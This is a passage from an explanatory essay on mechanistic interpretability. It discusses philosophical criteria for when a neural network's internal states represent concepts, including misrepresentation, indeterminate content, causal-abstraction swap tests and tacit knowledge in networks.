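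The paper uses three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding:

| Criterion | What it requires | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The vehicle carries information about the property | Predict the property from it on new inputs |
| Use | The network uses that information for the task | Change the vehicle and check the output |
| Misrepresentation | The vehicle can be wrong about the property | Find inputs on which it is wrong and check that the output follows the wrong value |

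*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends Harding's work as a practical guide to choosing probes and interventions, but notes that other theories of content could suggest different methods.

The misrepresentation criterion is necessary because information and use alone do not explain how a state can be mistaken. Smoke carries information about fire, but it is not mistaken when there is no fire. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that even a system's use of such a relation does not fully account for truth and falsehood. The swaps that carried Gemma's wrong answers from one science question into another came close to testing misrepresentation.

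It can be hard to say when a representation is wrong. Suppose the network treats one pair of different faces as the same. Under the simple algorithm, it has misrepresented them. But a more complicated algorithm with an exception for this pair matches the network perfectly, and under that algorithm there is no error. Calling it an error means preferring the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit. This may be justified if the simpler algorithm predicts new cases better, or if the larger system tends to correct the network's answer. The same choice arises whenever a high-level description fails on a small group of inputs.

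Testing new kinds of input helps with this choice. If the network represents sameness in general, it should also be able to compare two arrows. If it fails, its variable represents sameness only within a narrower domain, such as faces. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts a very permissive definition of implementing an algorithm, but argues that a good explanation of behaviour should usually predict what the system does beyond the cases already tested. This is a sensible standard for interpretability too, because a concept is of little use if it works only on the test prompts.

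### When the role does not settle the content

One objection is that several contents can fit the same role. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image, and the image produces an activation. All three help cause the activation, so a causal connection alone does not determine which one it represents. The paper suggests also looking at the parts of the system that use the representation.

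That helps but does not always give a unique answer. *Use and usability* (2026) notes that showing a representation is used need not reveal its format or specific content. Several algorithms can also pass the same swap test, as the sum and product did in the threshold network.

Even a complete account of the network's internal mechanisms may not determine what its representations are about. Suppose two copies of the threshold network have identical weights, but one receives numbers of apples and the other receives amounts in euros. Every intervention has the same effect in both, but the sum neuron represents a number of apples in one and an amount of money in the other. An experimenter therefore can't identify the full concept from the network alone. This does not refute the account based on roles, because that account assumes that the inputs already have content.

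The same problem arises in the stitching experiment with coloured patches. The state produced by a red patch might have the same effect on the output as the state produced by a handwritten 0, even though their causes are completely different. Claims about shared concepts therefore need evidence about which inputs produce each representation as well as how each one affects the output.

### Networks that do not compute with discrete features

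Another objection is that a network may not use a separate representation for every concept that describes its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called knowledge without such a representation tacit. For example, a chess program might rank one move above another because a long search found that it led to better results. The program eventually stores the ranking, but the reasons for it may depend on the whole search, with no single state that represents them.

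*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a small circuit that compares two pairs of objects and stores two values, whether the objects in the first pair are the same and whether both pairs have the same relation. The output depends only on the second value, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects. An observer can work out from the stored values whether the objects in the second pair are the same, but the circuit never uses that fact as an intermediate step.

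One can still translate this circuit into the usual algorithm, which compares each pair and then compares the results. But to reproduce the effect of changing the algorithm's variable for the first pair, the experimenter must replace the rule that computes the final answer, because copying stored values from another input is not always enough. The paper accepts that such a translation can count as an implementation, but acknowledges the intuition that the circuit does not really use the algorithm.

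Despite this objection, a well-controlled pass is evidence that the network has a usable vehicle for that variable on the tested inputs. The vehicle doesn't have to be a single direction, as the circle of weekdays shows. The objection matters more for failed searches and for attempts to list all of a model's concepts. For example, if a model behaves as though it has a goal but no feature for that goal turns up, the goal may still be a good description of the way many parts of the model work together. It may then be more useful to test whether the goal predicts the model's behaviour in new situations than to look for the missing feature.
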